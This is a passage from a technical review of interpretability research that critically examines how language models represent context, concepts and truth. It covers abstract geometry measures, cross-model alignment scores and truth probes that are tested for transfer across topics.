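Zeng and Wang draw four new pseudowords for each session, such as "baf", "teq" and "zir", so that the model can't rely on associations it already has. Each word has a correct response, "left" or "right", which earns $5 or $25. The correct response to every word reverses between two hidden contexts, and the context switches without notice every 15 to 32 trials. A session has 10 to 16 of these blocks and at most 320 trials.

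The prompt is a growing list with one line per completed trial, giving the word, the correct response and the reward. To test the model on the next trial, Zeng and Wang add only the new word and check which is the more probable next token, "left" or "right". They then complete the line with the correct response, whatever the model chose. The prompt therefore never includes the results of the model's mistakes, whereas the monkeys and patients saw the results of theirs. It contains solved examples in which "baf right" replaces "baf left" at some point.

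A model can work out from that one line that the other three words have flipped too. Zeng and Wang define inference as answering correctly for words that haven't yet appeared since the switch. A model that learns each word separately will get these wrong, because all its evidence about them comes from the old context.

Zeng and Wang tested 11 open models from 2024: four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Each model completed 30 sessions. They counted a session only if the model did better than chance on the last trial before each switch, which shows that it had learned the current rules. They labelled a session "inference present" if accuracy on the first inference trial after each switch, taken over the whole session, was significantly above 50%.

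Only 16.2% of sessions passed this test, which is demanding because a session has only 9 to 15 switches. In a session with 12 switches, the model must get at least 10 of the 12 trials right to pass. A model with a true accuracy of 75% would pass in only 39% of such sessions, so the "inference absent" group probably includes some sessions with imperfect inference.

Zeng and Wang also gave the task to 58 people and report that people inferred more often than the models. However, they excluded the 17 people whose overall accuracy was below 80%, while the models only had to beat chance just before the switches. Someone who relearned all four words separately would make about four errors in an average block of 23 or 24 trials, for an accuracy of 83%. The 80% rule therefore keeps people who relearn carefully but removes slower ones, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the models.

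### What changed when the models inferred

Zeng and Wang took activations at two points in each trial. The *baseline stage* is the last token before the new word, and the *stimulus stage* is the position after the word, just before the response. They concatenated the activations from all layers except the embeddings and the final layer into one vector and scaled it to a length of 1. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so the later layers probably dominate this vector.

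The analysis used only correct trials, sorted into eight conditions by context, response and reward, with 15 trials drawn from each. Each word has one correct response and one reward in each context, so each condition contains a single word in a single context. This allowed a second analysis of the same eight conditions, arranged as four words in two contexts.

The table shows the results at the stimulus stage.

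| Variable and analysis | Inference | Decoding accuracy | CCGP | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, by response and reward | Present | 0.861 | 0.666 | 0.549 |
| | Absent | 0.728 | 0.576 | 0.468 |
| Context, across words | Present | 0.862 | 0.850 | 0.495 |
| | Absent | 0.788 | 0.754 | 0.407 |
| Word identity, across contexts | Present | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.954 |
| | Absent | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.966 |

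In the first analysis, context CCGP was 0.090 higher in sessions with inference (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.130) and PS was 0.081 higher (0.048 to 0.114). Zeng and Wang describe this as a selective strengthening of abstract geometry rather than a general rise in decoding accuracy. In support of this, the response became easier to decode but its coding directions became less parallel, and both CCGP and PS fell for the reward. However, decoding accuracy for context rose by 0.133, more than CCGP or PS did.

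In sessions with inference, CCGP for context is 0.666 in the analysis by response and reward and 0.850 in the analysis across words, although both use the same eight conditions. The values differ because of how the conditions are split. The splits in the analysis across words are all matched, but 12 of the 16 in the analysis by response and reward hold out different words in the two contexts, so a probe that relies on the word misclassifies the held-out trials.

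If context had a strong, clean direction of its own, a support vector machine could separate the training data without using the word. When the context signal is weak compared with the noise, the probe relies partly on the word and loses accuracy on the test trials. The 0.850 figure is therefore the better estimate of how well a context probe generalizes to new words, as the task requires.

### Scores below chance in the lower layers

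To see where in the model these effects arose, Zeng and Wang divided each model's layers into lower, middle and higher thirds. Probes could identify the word with an accuracy of at least 0.99 at every depth, including the lower third, but context developed later. In the analysis by response and reward, context decoding was almost the same with and without inference in the middle third (0.711 and 0.708), but much better with inference in the higher third (0.881 against 0.701). In the higher third, CCGP was also 0.155 higher with inference, and PS was 0.064 higher. In the analysis across words, context CCGP in the higher third was 0.916 with inference and 0.814 without. Context CCGP in the higher layers also increased during a session as the model saw more switches.

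The lower third is harder to interpret. Averaged over models, context had a CCGP of only 0.29 and a PS of 0.14 there. If a layer encoded only the word, the 12 splits that hold out different words would each score 0 and the four that hold out the same word would each score 0.5, for an average of 0.125. A CCGP of 0.29 is what we would expect from a layer that encodes mostly the word, plus some noise or a weak context signal, and does not mean that the context direction reverses.

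Ordinary decoding of context was also below chance in the lower third, at 0.449 with inference and 0.346 without. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on errors in brain-imaging analysis, describes a possible cause. An experimenter may balance a property across the whole dataset, but cross-validation then splits the data without preserving that balance. In Zeng and Wang's samples, each word occurs 15 times in each context. If more of the context 1 trials for "baf" happen to fall in the test set, the training set has more "baf" trials from context 2. A probe that relies on the word will then predict context 2, which is wrong for most of the "baf" test trials.

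If a probe can read only the word and guesses the context in which that word was more common in training, its expected accuracy is 0.375 with five random folds that each contain 12 trials from each context. This is between the two observed values. Both lower-third results could therefore arise in layers with little or no information about context, so the significant difference between them is little evidence about inference. Keeping each word equally common in both contexts within every fold would remove the bias.

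Zeng and Wang's sampling could push decoding accuracy in the opposite direction, because copies of the same trial can end up in both the training and test folds. This will mostly affect sessions with many errors, which are more likely to be those without inference, so it would make the gap in accuracy between the groups look smaller than it is.

### More parallel, or just further apart?

The rise in PS could simply reflect the two contexts moving further apart, rather than a change in geometry. Each condition mean comes from only 15 trials, so greater separation alone would raise the measured PS.

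A stronger context signal, with no change in the angle between the true coding directions, could explain much of the difference between the groups with and without inference. In the analysis across words, PS was 0.407 without inference and 0.495 with it. If the true coding directions were perfectly parallel in both groups and PS fell below 1 only because of sampling error, moving the contexts 20% further apart would be enough to produce this increase. For a difference-of-means probe with equal noise in every direction, the same change would raise decoding accuracy from 0.788 to about 0.85, close to the observed 0.862.

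These simplifying assumptions are probably not quite right. Real coding directions for context are unlikely to be exactly parallel across words, and the support vector machine is a different classifier from the one assumed. A cross-validated PS, computed from separate halves of the trials, would show how much of the rise remains, but Zeng and Wang use the plain version.

Words differ much more than contexts do in these activations, so the same sampling error barely affects the coding directions for words. The gap between a PS of 0.95 for word identity and 0.5 for context could partly reflect that difference in signal strength.

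### Before the word appears

At the baseline stage, the model has read the history but not the next word. Context was already easy to decode, with an accuracy of 0.895 in sessions without inference and 0.921 in sessions with it. The corresponding scores were 0.884 and 0.911 for CCGP, and 0.598 and 0.702 for PS. All six scores were higher than at the stimulus stage.

Courellis (2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes the human study, reports a different result for the human hippocampus. Before the image appeared, hippocampal neurons encoded context in an abstract format only in sessions where the patient inferred the rule. One other area, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, also had a context code linked to inference at this stage. Zeng and Wang suggest that the models differ from the patients because of the text history. A patient has to remember the context from one trial to the next,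 but a language model has every earlier line in its input. Blocks are also long, so on most trials the last few lines make the current context clear, whether or not the model would have generalized from the first of them.

Calling the model's baseline code abstract is problematic. The eight conditions appear to be labelled by the upcoming word, response and reward, since decoding of word identity was close to chance at this stage. But the task picks the upcoming word at random, so nothing in the text yet determines it, and the four conditions within a context should have practically the same mean. Leaving one of them out of training therefore doesn't test the probe on anything new, and CCGP becomes another estimate of ordinary decoding accuracy.

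Consistent with this, CCGP was within about 0.01 of decoding accuracy in both groups. In the analysis across words, it was slightly higher than decoding accuracy (0.818 against 0.794 with inference). The true PS should also be nearly 1 here, so the measured values of 0.598 and 0.702 would mostly reflect how far apart the contexts are relative to sampling error. The baseline results are good evidence that the models keep track of context before the next word, but they can't show that the code generalizes across words.

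In the human study, by contrast, the baseline analysis examined what persisted from the previous trial. Those conditions could differ because the patient had just seen a particular image and received a particular reward. Labelling the language model's baseline activations by the previous line would make the two experiments more comparable.

The language models and the patients also differ after the stimulus appears. In the hippocampus, probes decoded the image about equally well with and without inference (0.76 and 0.73), but CCGP and PS for the image both rose significantly when patients inferred the rule. Courellis concludes that the codes for image and context reorganized together. In the language models, word identity generalized almost perfectly in both groups, which left little room for a similar increase. In that respect the models are more like the patients' ventral temporal cortex,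 a visual area where image codes generalized well between contexts whether or not the patient inferred the rule.

### Is it inference or model size?

The difference between the groups could partly reflect model size, because larger models inferred the rule more often and the permutation test shuffles sessions from all models together.

A large enough difference between models could explain the result. Suppose half the sessions come from small models that pass the inference test 2% of the time, and half from large models that pass it 30% of the time, which gives the observed overall rate of 16%. Large models then account for 94% of the sessions with inference but only 42% of those without. If context CCGP were about 0.17 higher in large models than in small ones, it would average 0.09 higher in sessions with inference than in those without, even if CCGP were unrelated to inference within each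 model.

Across the 11 models, the rank correlation with model size was 0.49 for context CCGP and 0.40 for PS. Neither was significant, though with 11 models only a strong correlation would be. Context decoding accuracy did increase significantly with model size.

Zeng and Wang report several checks, most of which leave this question open. The difference between groups remained when they removed the features that responded most strongly to single variables, and when they matched the lengths of the activation vectors, but neither check compares sessions from the same model. They also measured attention, the mechanism by which a transformer copies information from earlier tokens. Sessions in which attention shifted more after a switch had higher context CCGP and PS (rank correlations up to 0.40 and 0.44), but this analysis also pooled the models.

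Their comparison of correct and incorrect trials is more useful here. Within sessions with inference, context geometry was weaker on trials where the model made a mistake, especially as measured by PS. Model size is unlikely to explain this, since every session with at least one error supplies both kinds of trial. However, errors tend to cluster soon after a switch, when the history still consists mostly of examples from the old context, so the recent rule change may cause both the weaker geometry and the mistakes. Comparing correct and incorrect trials the same number of trials after a switch would test this explanation.

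### Training on the task

The strongest evidence for a link between geometry and inference comes from two experiments in which Zeng and Wang trained the models and measured them again. Each model is compared with itself before training, so model size no longer confounds the comparison.

Both experiments used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. The training sessions had the same structure as the test sessions but used different pseudowords and new random trial sequences.

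For the first experiment, the researchers trained the models to predict the response and reward on each line. They left out the trial immediately after each switch, which a model could get right only by luck. After training, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.77. The geometry of context also changed, mostly in the middle and higher layers.

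| Context, all layers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.750 | 0.869 |
| CCGP | 0.591 | 0.666 |
| PS | 0.481 | 0.638 |

The training objective didn't include geometry, so the result shows that a more abstract context code can develop as a by-product of learning the task, but not that the models needed the new geometry. The objective included the correct answers on inference trials, so it trained inference directly, and anything else that changed during training would also appear linked to the improvement. The same uncertainty applies to Ito and colleagues' pretrained networks, where PS rose along with accuracy on new combinations of rules.

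### Training on parallelism alone

The second experiment approached the question from the other side. Zeng and Wang dropped the prediction objective and trained the models only to make coding directions parallel, using a loss they call GeoStruct. It works as follows:

1. Average the activations at the stimulus stage within each of the eight conditions.
2. For context, take the difference between the two contexts at each of the four combinations of response and reward.
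3. Penalize the model to the extent that these four difference vectors are not parallel.
4. Do the same for response and for reward, and add up the three penalties.

The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.63 on the first inference trial and from 0.71 to 0.82 a few trials later. Zeng and Wang conclude that strengthening abstract geometry can improve inference even without training on the task's answers.

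The loss uses the true context, the correct response and the reward on every trial to sort activations into conditions. The part that concerns the response heavily penalizes a layer that encodes only the word. For example, if "baf" belongs to "left" and "teq" to "right" in context 1, the difference between left and right is "baf" minus "teq". In context 2 the responses flip, so the difference becomes "teq" minus "baf", which points in the opposite direction and makes the loss high.

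These differences can be parallel only if the model encodes something that goes with "left" in both contexts. No fixed property of a word does that, so the model has to combine the word with the current context, which gives the answer to the trial. GeoStruct therefore trains the middle of the network to compute the correct response, so we should expect the model's answers to improve.

Still, the result isn't trivial. The loss never refers to the tokens "left" and "right", and it would be just as low if the direction for "left" pointed anywhere else in activation space. The later layers must have been able to turn the new code into the correct token, perhaps because the training strengthened a direction they already used. This is informative about how the models work, but it doesn't separate the effect of parallelism from the effect of knowing the answer.

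Two control experiments would help, but Zeng and Wang describe neither. One would train the same layers to make context, response and reward linearly decodable, without requiring the directions to be parallel. If inference improved just as much, parallelism would not be the reason. The other would apply GeoStruct to context alone, so that the loss no longer contained the correct responses.

They did vary which layers received the training, with the following results.

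| Layers trained | Gain on the first inference trial | Change in context geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.048 | CCGP from 0.29 to 0.36 and PS from 0.14 to 0.28 in the lower layers, little change elsewhere |
| Middle | 0.166 | CCGP of about 0.66 and PS of 0.67 to 0.78 in the middle and higher layers |
| Higher | 0.206 | PS of about 0.87 in the higher layers |
| All | 0.178 | Mainly in the middle and higher layers |

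The gain from training the lower layers was not significant after correction for four comparisons. The other three comparisons each had a corrected *P* of 0.0052. If the test included all 11 models, the smallest possible corrected *P* is about 0.004, so nearly every model must have improved.

Zeng and Wang take the pattern as support for their account, because behaviour improved most where the geometry improved most. The supervision account predicts the same pattern. A model needs several layers to infer the context from earlier lines and combine it with the current word to compute the correct response. The lower layers come before this computation is complete, so training them could not produce parallel response directions or supply the answer to the layers above.

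Comparing the two experiments also suggests that higher parallelism does not necessarily go with better inference. Training the higher layers with GeoStruct raised their PS to about 0.87, while the PS after prediction training was only 0.638, averaged over all layers. Accuracy on the first inference trial rose by 0.32 after prediction training but by only 0.206 after GeoStruct training of the higher layers. The comparison is rough because the PS figures cover different sets of layers.

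Nobody appears to have repeated Zeng and Wang's experiments or published a reply. The nearest independent evidence comes from *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, which identifies a subspace of the residual stream that different contexts share when a model infers a pattern from examples in its prompt. The subspace appears in the intermediate layers, and its alignment across contexts increases with the number of examples. Removing it from the activations made performance significantly worse, and restoring it in a corrupted run recovered performance. These interventions avoid the main weakness of GeoStruct because they leave the model's weights unchanged and don't teach it any answers. They show that the models use what the subspace contains. But removing the subspace takes away the information along with its geometry, so they can't show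 that the model would do worse if the same information were there in a less parallel form.

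## Parallelism between prompts and between models

Zeng and Wang compared coding directions within one set of activations, but other researchers use the parallelism score to compare two sets. They take the offset from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", in each set and check whether the two offsets are parallel. The sets can come from one model under two prompts or from two different models.

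Researchers usually average the cosine over all pairs of concepts, or over a random sample of pairs. If the offsets have similar lengths, this average is close to the average cosine between a concept's two vectors after subtracting each space's mean activation. This is because summing the dot products of all the offsets gives the same result, apart from a constant factor, as summing the dot products of each concept's two centred vectors. Using offsets mainly removes any shift that affects all concepts equally.

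### Making two spaces comparable

Activations from one model under two prompts share the same coordinates, so their offsets are directly comparable. Different models have different numbers of dimensions, and even two models of the same size have unrelated axes if they started training from different random weights.

The usual solution has three steps. Principal component analysis reduces both spaces to the same number of dimensions. Whitening then rescales each space so that its variance is equal in every direction. Finally, *orthogonal Procrustes alignment* finds the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings matching items as close together as possible. The rotation preserves distances and angles within a space, but it can create agreement between spaces because it has many free parameters.

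Suppose two whitened spaces of 500 dimensions are unrelated. After the best rotation, the average cosine between matching items is about 0.19 with 10,000 items, 0.64 with 1,000 and exactly 1 with 501. These figures apply to the items used to fit the rotation. On new items the average is zero, so researchers should fit the rotation on one set of items and compute the score on another. *Double Trouble* (2026), a study of bilingual and English-only language models, fits the rotation on a separate list of English words.

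Testing on held-out items doesn't remove every effect of the alignment. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of spaces with a known correlation. When the true value was 0.5, aligning the spaces with a rotation gave an estimate of 0.496 on held-out data, but an unrestricted linear map gave 0.588. The linear map's estimate may be higher because the map can give more weight to the dimensions on which the spaces agree. Overfitting is a less likely cause, since there were 50,000 training points in 64 dimensions.

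Other measures compare two spaces without aligning them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the similarity between every pair of items in each space and correlates the two lists. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) makes a similar comparison. These measures also have a chance level above zero in some settings. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that the chance level of measures such as CKA grows with the ratio of dimensions to items, and that picking the best-matching pair of layers raises it further. They estimate this level by shuffling which items correspond and repeating the whole analysis, including the search over layers.

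### One model with more or fewer examples

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, applied the parallelism score to one model under different prompts. They gave Llama 3 70B a "reverse dictionary" task, in which the model reads a description and must produce the word for it. Each prompt began with 1 to 120 solved examples, each consisting of a description, an arrow and the word. The test descriptions came from a database of 1,854 everyday objects, a fifth of which were reserved for the examples.

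The researchers took the activation at the arrow after the test description, in the model's second-to-last layer. For each pair of objects, they computed the cosine between the offsets under two different prompts, then averaged over all pairs. There would be about 1.1 million pairs if they used every test object.

The parallelism score (PS) between the space formed with one example and the space formed with 120 was 0.840. It reached 0.974 with 24 examples and rose little after that. Accuracy followed the same pattern, rising from 79.5% to 89.5%. The rank correlation between PS and accuracy was 0.976, but the data points all come from the same model given different numbers of examples, and any two quantities that improve with more examples and then level off would correlate strongly.

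Xu and colleagues report no null model for PS. Shuffling the objects in one space would bring the average close to zero, so 0.840 is certainly not chance. The more serious concern is that two features of the experiment favour parallel offsets regardless of how the model organizes concepts:

- The test description is the same under both prompts and comes immediately before the arrow, so the two activations have most of their relevant input in common.
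- The second-to-last layer is close to the output. If the model is about to produce "moon" under both prompts, its activations should already be similar in the directions that determine the next word. This would also link PS to accuracy, because a prompt that leads to more wrong words would produce more activations that differ from the reference.

A stronger test would use different descriptions of the same object. Xu and colleagues tested the model on three alternative descriptions of each object, and its accuracy was 83.0%. A parallelism score between the original and alternative descriptions, measured in a middle layer, would show whether the offsets depend on the concept or on the wording.

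Averaging over all pairs also makes a high score easier to reach, because most pairs consist of very different objects. If each vector changes by a similar amount between prompts, a long offset rotates less than a short one. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) found this pattern in NLLB-200, a translation model that covers about 200 languages. The consistency of the offset between two concepts across languages correlated at 0.84 with the distance between the concepts. To remove the agreement that comes only from two concepts being far apart, the study also subtracted each concept's average over languages and the shift common to each language, then compared what was left.

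Xu and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with other models using representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead of the parallelism score (PS). Models with representations more similar to Llama 3 70B's did better on the reverse dictionary task (rank correlation 0.870) and on seven other language tasks (0.831). Larger models also did better on the reverse dictionary task, so size may explain part of this relationship.

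### How context moves a concept

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral template, "Thinking of the following concept:", and in five others that each emphasize one aspect of the word, such as its category or the feelings it evokes. They studied a word's *displacement*, which is its activation in one of the five templates minus its activation in the neutral one.

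They conclude that context moves each concept in its own direction and that no single vector captures the movement. Part of their evidence is that the first principal component of the displacements explains at most 15% of their variance. However, principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, so it can't detect a movement that all words share.

Their other statistic suggests a large shared movement. The mean squared angle between a displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space this large would be about 90 degrees from any average. From these angles, the average cosine between the displacements of two words should be roughly 0.4 to 0.6. This average cosine is the PS for context across words, and it is close to the 0.5 that Zeng and Wang found for context in their task.

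The shared movement could come from the wording of the templates alone, since every word in a given template follows the same tokens. The rest of the movement differs from word to word, so it is more interesting to ask whether that part is similar in different models.

To test this, Hu and colleagues predicted displacements in one model from similarities in another:

1. Set aside a fifth of the words for testing.
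2. In Qwen2.5-7B, measure how similar a test word's displacement is to the displacement of each training word.
3. In a second model, use these similarities as weights to average the training words' displacements. The result is the prediction for the test word.
4. Subtract the mean training displacement from both the prediction and the true displacement, and compute the cosine between them.

The cosine was positive in all three target models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, at each of three depths. It was close to zero when the weights were shuffled or the prediction was replaced with random noise. The method needs no rotation because it transfers only the similarities from one model to the other.

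Subtracting the mean removes the most obvious form of trivial parallelism, a shift common to all words, but the displacements may still just reproduce the similarities between the words themselves. Suppose a template shrinks the word-specific part of each activation by a fifth. After the common shift is removed, each displacement is −0.2 times the word's own vector, so similar words have similar displacements. Hu and colleagues show separately that the arrangement of words within a template is largely similar across models, with a CKA above 0.7 at matching depths for most pairs. That similarity could be enough to make the predictions work.

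The shuffled baseline can't detect this, because shuffling destroys the similarities between words as well as those between displacements. A better control would take the weights from the words' activations in the neutral template. If those weights predicted displacements equally well, there would be no evidence that the models share anything specific about the effect of context.

The better a model did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the more closely its displacements resembled those in Qwen2.5-32B (correlation 0.779 for CKA). But better models may also arrange words more similarly, which could explain why their displacements are similar.

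### Displacements across 44 models

Shang and colleagues compared 25 vision models and 19 language models to test the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the proposal that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. They matched the models on photographs and their captions, or on concepts, each represented by the average activation over its members. After reducing each model's activations to 500 dimensions and whitening them, they fitted a rotation on 10,000 items and tested it on 10,000 others.

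They then computed two scores. *Pointwise similarity* is the cosine between an item's vectors in the two models. *Displacement similarity* is the cosine between the offsets from one item to another in the two models.

| Models compared | Pointwise, samples | Displacement, samples | Pointwise, concepts | Displacement, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
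| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between items but not the items' locations. However, most of the gap between their pointwise and offset scores comes from how they treat the mean. They centre the activations to fit the rotation, then add each model's mean back before computing pointwise similarity. As they note, the mean cancels out of every offset, so it affects only the pointwise score.

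Without the restored means, the two scores should have been nearly equal, because the average cosine between offsets is close to the average cosine between centred vectors. The means can produce the gap without being especially large. For two language models with means at right angles, an average cosine of 0.73 falls to 0.36 if each mean is about as long as the typical distance between an item and the mean.

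A third score supports this explanation. It measures whether the difference between the two models' vectors is the same across items. For a large CLIP vision model and MAE, a smaller vision model, the score was 0.996, so a nearly constant shift separates their vectors. Pointwise similarity for this pair was only 0.059, while displacement similarity was 0.376.

Fine-tuning a CLIP model to classify images changed its pointwise similarity to the original by less than 0.05, but lowered displacement similarity in the deep layers from 1.0 to 0.72. The means may also explain this difference, because a large mean that fine-tuning left in place would keep pointwise similarity high while the arrangement of the items changed.

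The architecture doesn't explain the displacement scores, because displacement similarity was near zero for a baseline of untrained models with different random weights. Overfitting by the rotation is also excluded, because the rotation was tested on held-out items. But the researchers split the concepts at random, so closely related ones, such as two breeds of dog, could be divided between the fitting and test sets. The test therefore doesn't show that the rotation would work in an unfamiliar domain.

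Comparisons with untrained models also can't measure how much of the agreement comes from shared training data. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their language models were trained on overlapping web text. Two language models given identical captions could also agree because they have learned similar things about individual words. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested whether words alone explain the agreement. They gave one model the original sentences and gave the other model versions that kept many of the words but changed the meaning or structure. Agreement fell most when they changed the logical scope, so it depends on more than vocabulary.

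The vision-language pairs are better evidence of shared structure because the two models receive different kinds of input. Their displacement similarity is only 0.31, but it doesn't require a vision model trained on captions, such as CLIP. DINO, which learns from images alone, scored 0.306 with Llama 3 8B, while a CLIP model of similar size scored 0.311.

All these scores depend on the preprocessing. Reducing each model to 20 dimensions instead of 500 raised displacement similarity from 0.45 to 0.69 for vision models and from 0.73 to 0.84 for language models. Higher scores for concepts than for samples are also expected, because averaging over a concept's members removes much of the variation that differs between models.

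### Agreement between spaces and abstraction within one

None of these scores shows whether a model encodes a variable such as truth abstractly. In the tetrahedron version of the constructed example, a truth probe doesn't transfer from affirmative to negated statements. If a second model contains a rotated copy of this tetrahedron, then after alignment every offset in one model is parallel to the matching offset in the other. Displacement similarity is therefore 1, although PS for truth is 0 within each model. The same would be true of almost any scattered arrangement of points that both models contained.

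Comparing a single model under two prompts is closer to measuring a parallelism score, because the offset from "cat" to "dog" is a coding direction and the prompt is the other variable. The results of Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that a model encodes an object's identity in much the same way regardless of the number of examples. They don't show that a broader property, such as being alive, has the same direction for cats and dogs as for trees.

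Averages over random pairs are also insensitive to any single variable. Suppose truth accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations of two models. Displacement similarity is about 0.99 if the models agree perfectly on everything else but their truth directions are unrelated after alignment, and about 0.01 if they agree only on truth. In either case, both models could encode truth abstractly.

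Agreement between models may be weakest for very similar sentences, and statements that differ only in truth are often very similar. Wu and Khosla found an average RSA of about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences from ordinary web text, but only about 0.10 when they counted only each sentence's closest neighbours (about 0.5% of the sentences).

One could test whether two models share a truth direction by fitting the rotation on unrelated text, applying it to one model's coding direction for truth, and comparing the result with the other model's coding direction. *Double Trouble* uses a similar design. After alignment, it measures where each concept falls along a chosen semantic contrast in the two models, then subtracts the average disagreement between separately trained English-only models. This baseline accounts for differences that arise between training runs even when the training language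 is the same.

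## Truth probes tested on new topics and tasks

Several research groups have trained a probe to separate true from false on one topic or task and tested it on another. In the neuroscientists' terms, which these groups don't use, true versus false is a dichotomy, and each combination of a truth value and a topic is a condition. Training on statements about cities and testing on statements about Spanish words is therefore one matched split of CCGP.

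Seven topics give 42 such splits if the probe trains on one topic and tests on another, and seven if it trains on six and tests on the remaining one. As with CCGP in general, the average scores from these two methods can differ a lot for the same activations. Most of these studies report AUROC, which does not evaluate the probe's decision threshold.

Some also report the cosine between two probes. This resembles the parallelism score (PS), but it can be low even when PS is 1.

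### Probe weights and coding directions

PS uses only mean activations, whereas logistic regression also tilts its weight vector away from noisy directions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) derive this tilt for unlimited data and two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix Σ. The weights then point along Σ⁻¹**d**, where **d** is the coding direction and Σ describes how much the activations vary along each axis and how variation on different axes is related.

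Suppose the step from false to true is (4, 4) for both science and history, so the parallelism score is 1. In science, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 3 along the second. In history, these are swapped. The best science probe points along (1, 1/9) and the best history probe along (1/9, 1), so the cosine between them is only 0.22.

The science probe also transfers poorly. With the data re-centred, its accuracy is 0.98 on science but 0.77 on history. A difference-of-means probe scores 0.90 on both. So probes can have a low cosine and transfer poorly even when the coding directions are exactly parallel.

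Regularization also affects the angle between probes. A very strong penalty on large weights pulls a logistic regression probe towards the difference of means, while a weak one lets it fit noise in the training data. If researchers tune the penalty separately for each task, the probes may differ for that reason alone. Limited data lowers the cosine further, so a useful ceiling is the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of one task's data.

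### Simple statements in three sizes of model

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model has one representation of truth that covers different topics and sentence forms. They wrote short statements from fixed templates about where cities are, what Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers is larger. They also borrowed messier test sets, including 1,200 claims about companies and nearly 32,000 assorted facts. They took activations from the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2 at the punctuation ending each statement.

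For transfer tests, they preferred the plain difference of means, which they call a mass-mean probe. The cosine between the mass-mean probes for two topics is exactly the parallelism score for truth across those topics. In the two larger models, mass-mean probes generalized about as well as logistic regression.

Some probes transferred very well to a new topic. In the 13B and 70B models, every type of probe trained on number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. The two topics share very little vocabulary, so the probes must rely on something more general than words about numbers.

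Transfer improved with model size, and plots of the number statements suggest why. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated cleanly for both "larger than" and "smaller than", but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both.

We would expect the 13B pattern if the most prominent direction encoded whether the first number is larger. A larger first number makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false, so this feature behaves like the product *s*·*c* in the constructed example. However, the plots show only the two directions with the most variance, so the 13B model could also have had a weaker direction for truth itself.

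Marks and Tegmark tested whether these directions affect the model's answers by adding them to its activations while it judged Spanish statements. In the 13B model, adding the difference-of-means direction from the city statements moved the verdict on false statements 77% of the way to the usual verdict on true ones. The logistic regression direction moved it only 13%, although both kinds of probe had classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore point in quite different directions. In the 70B model, the figures were 58% for difference of means and 55% for logistic regression.

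### Seven question-answering tasks

The main paper on the other side is *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), whose title states its conclusion. In the study, Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from seven datasets: four of general knowledge or reading comprehension (Natural Questions, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD), one of biology (BioASQ) and two of mathematics (SVAMP and GSM8K). Another language model marked each answer right or wrong, and logistic regression probes learned to predict the mark from the activations at the end of the answer.

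Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's tasks. The biology and mathematics probes mostly did not transfer, and performance dropped substantially for most other pairs of tasks. Most cosine similarities between probes were below 0.5, though the one between TriviaQA and Natural Questions was above 0.7. Pairs with higher cosine similarity transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

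Probes trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh still performed well below a probe trained on the seventh. A more elaborate classifier, which could send different inputs to 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. Thresholds were also unreliable. The six-task probes accepted 34% of incorrect answers on average, but at least 69% in about a fifth of the test runs.

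These results are good evidence that such a probe is unsafe to use on an unfamiliar task. They are weaker evidence about the coding directions, because several of the supporting arguments would also hold if those directions were parallel:

- The cosines compare classifier weights, which depend on each task's noise. A cosine of 0.3 would also be far from orthogonal in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where random directions have cosines close to zero.
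- The correlation between cosines and transfer doesn't show that differing truth directions cause the failures. In the science and history example, differences in noise lower both.
- The activations form separate clusters for each task, and the difference between right and wrong answers is small by comparison. But a large step between tasks doesn't change the angle between the steps from wrong to right within each task.
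- Adding up the seven probes' weights works about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. Azizian and colleagues argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. Opposed directions would, but seven identical ones would add up to the same direction.

They also show that no weighted combination of the other six probes matches a probe trained on the target task. This result has the same limitation, because the best weights for the target depend on the target's noise. Computing the differences of means and a cross-validated PS from Azizian and colleagues' data could settle the question.

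### Probes trained on common misconceptions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The models read each question with a right or wrong answer supplied. To limit overfitting, Cho and colleagues first reduced the activations to the five dimensions that varied most closely with the labels in the training data. They then tested the probes on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER).

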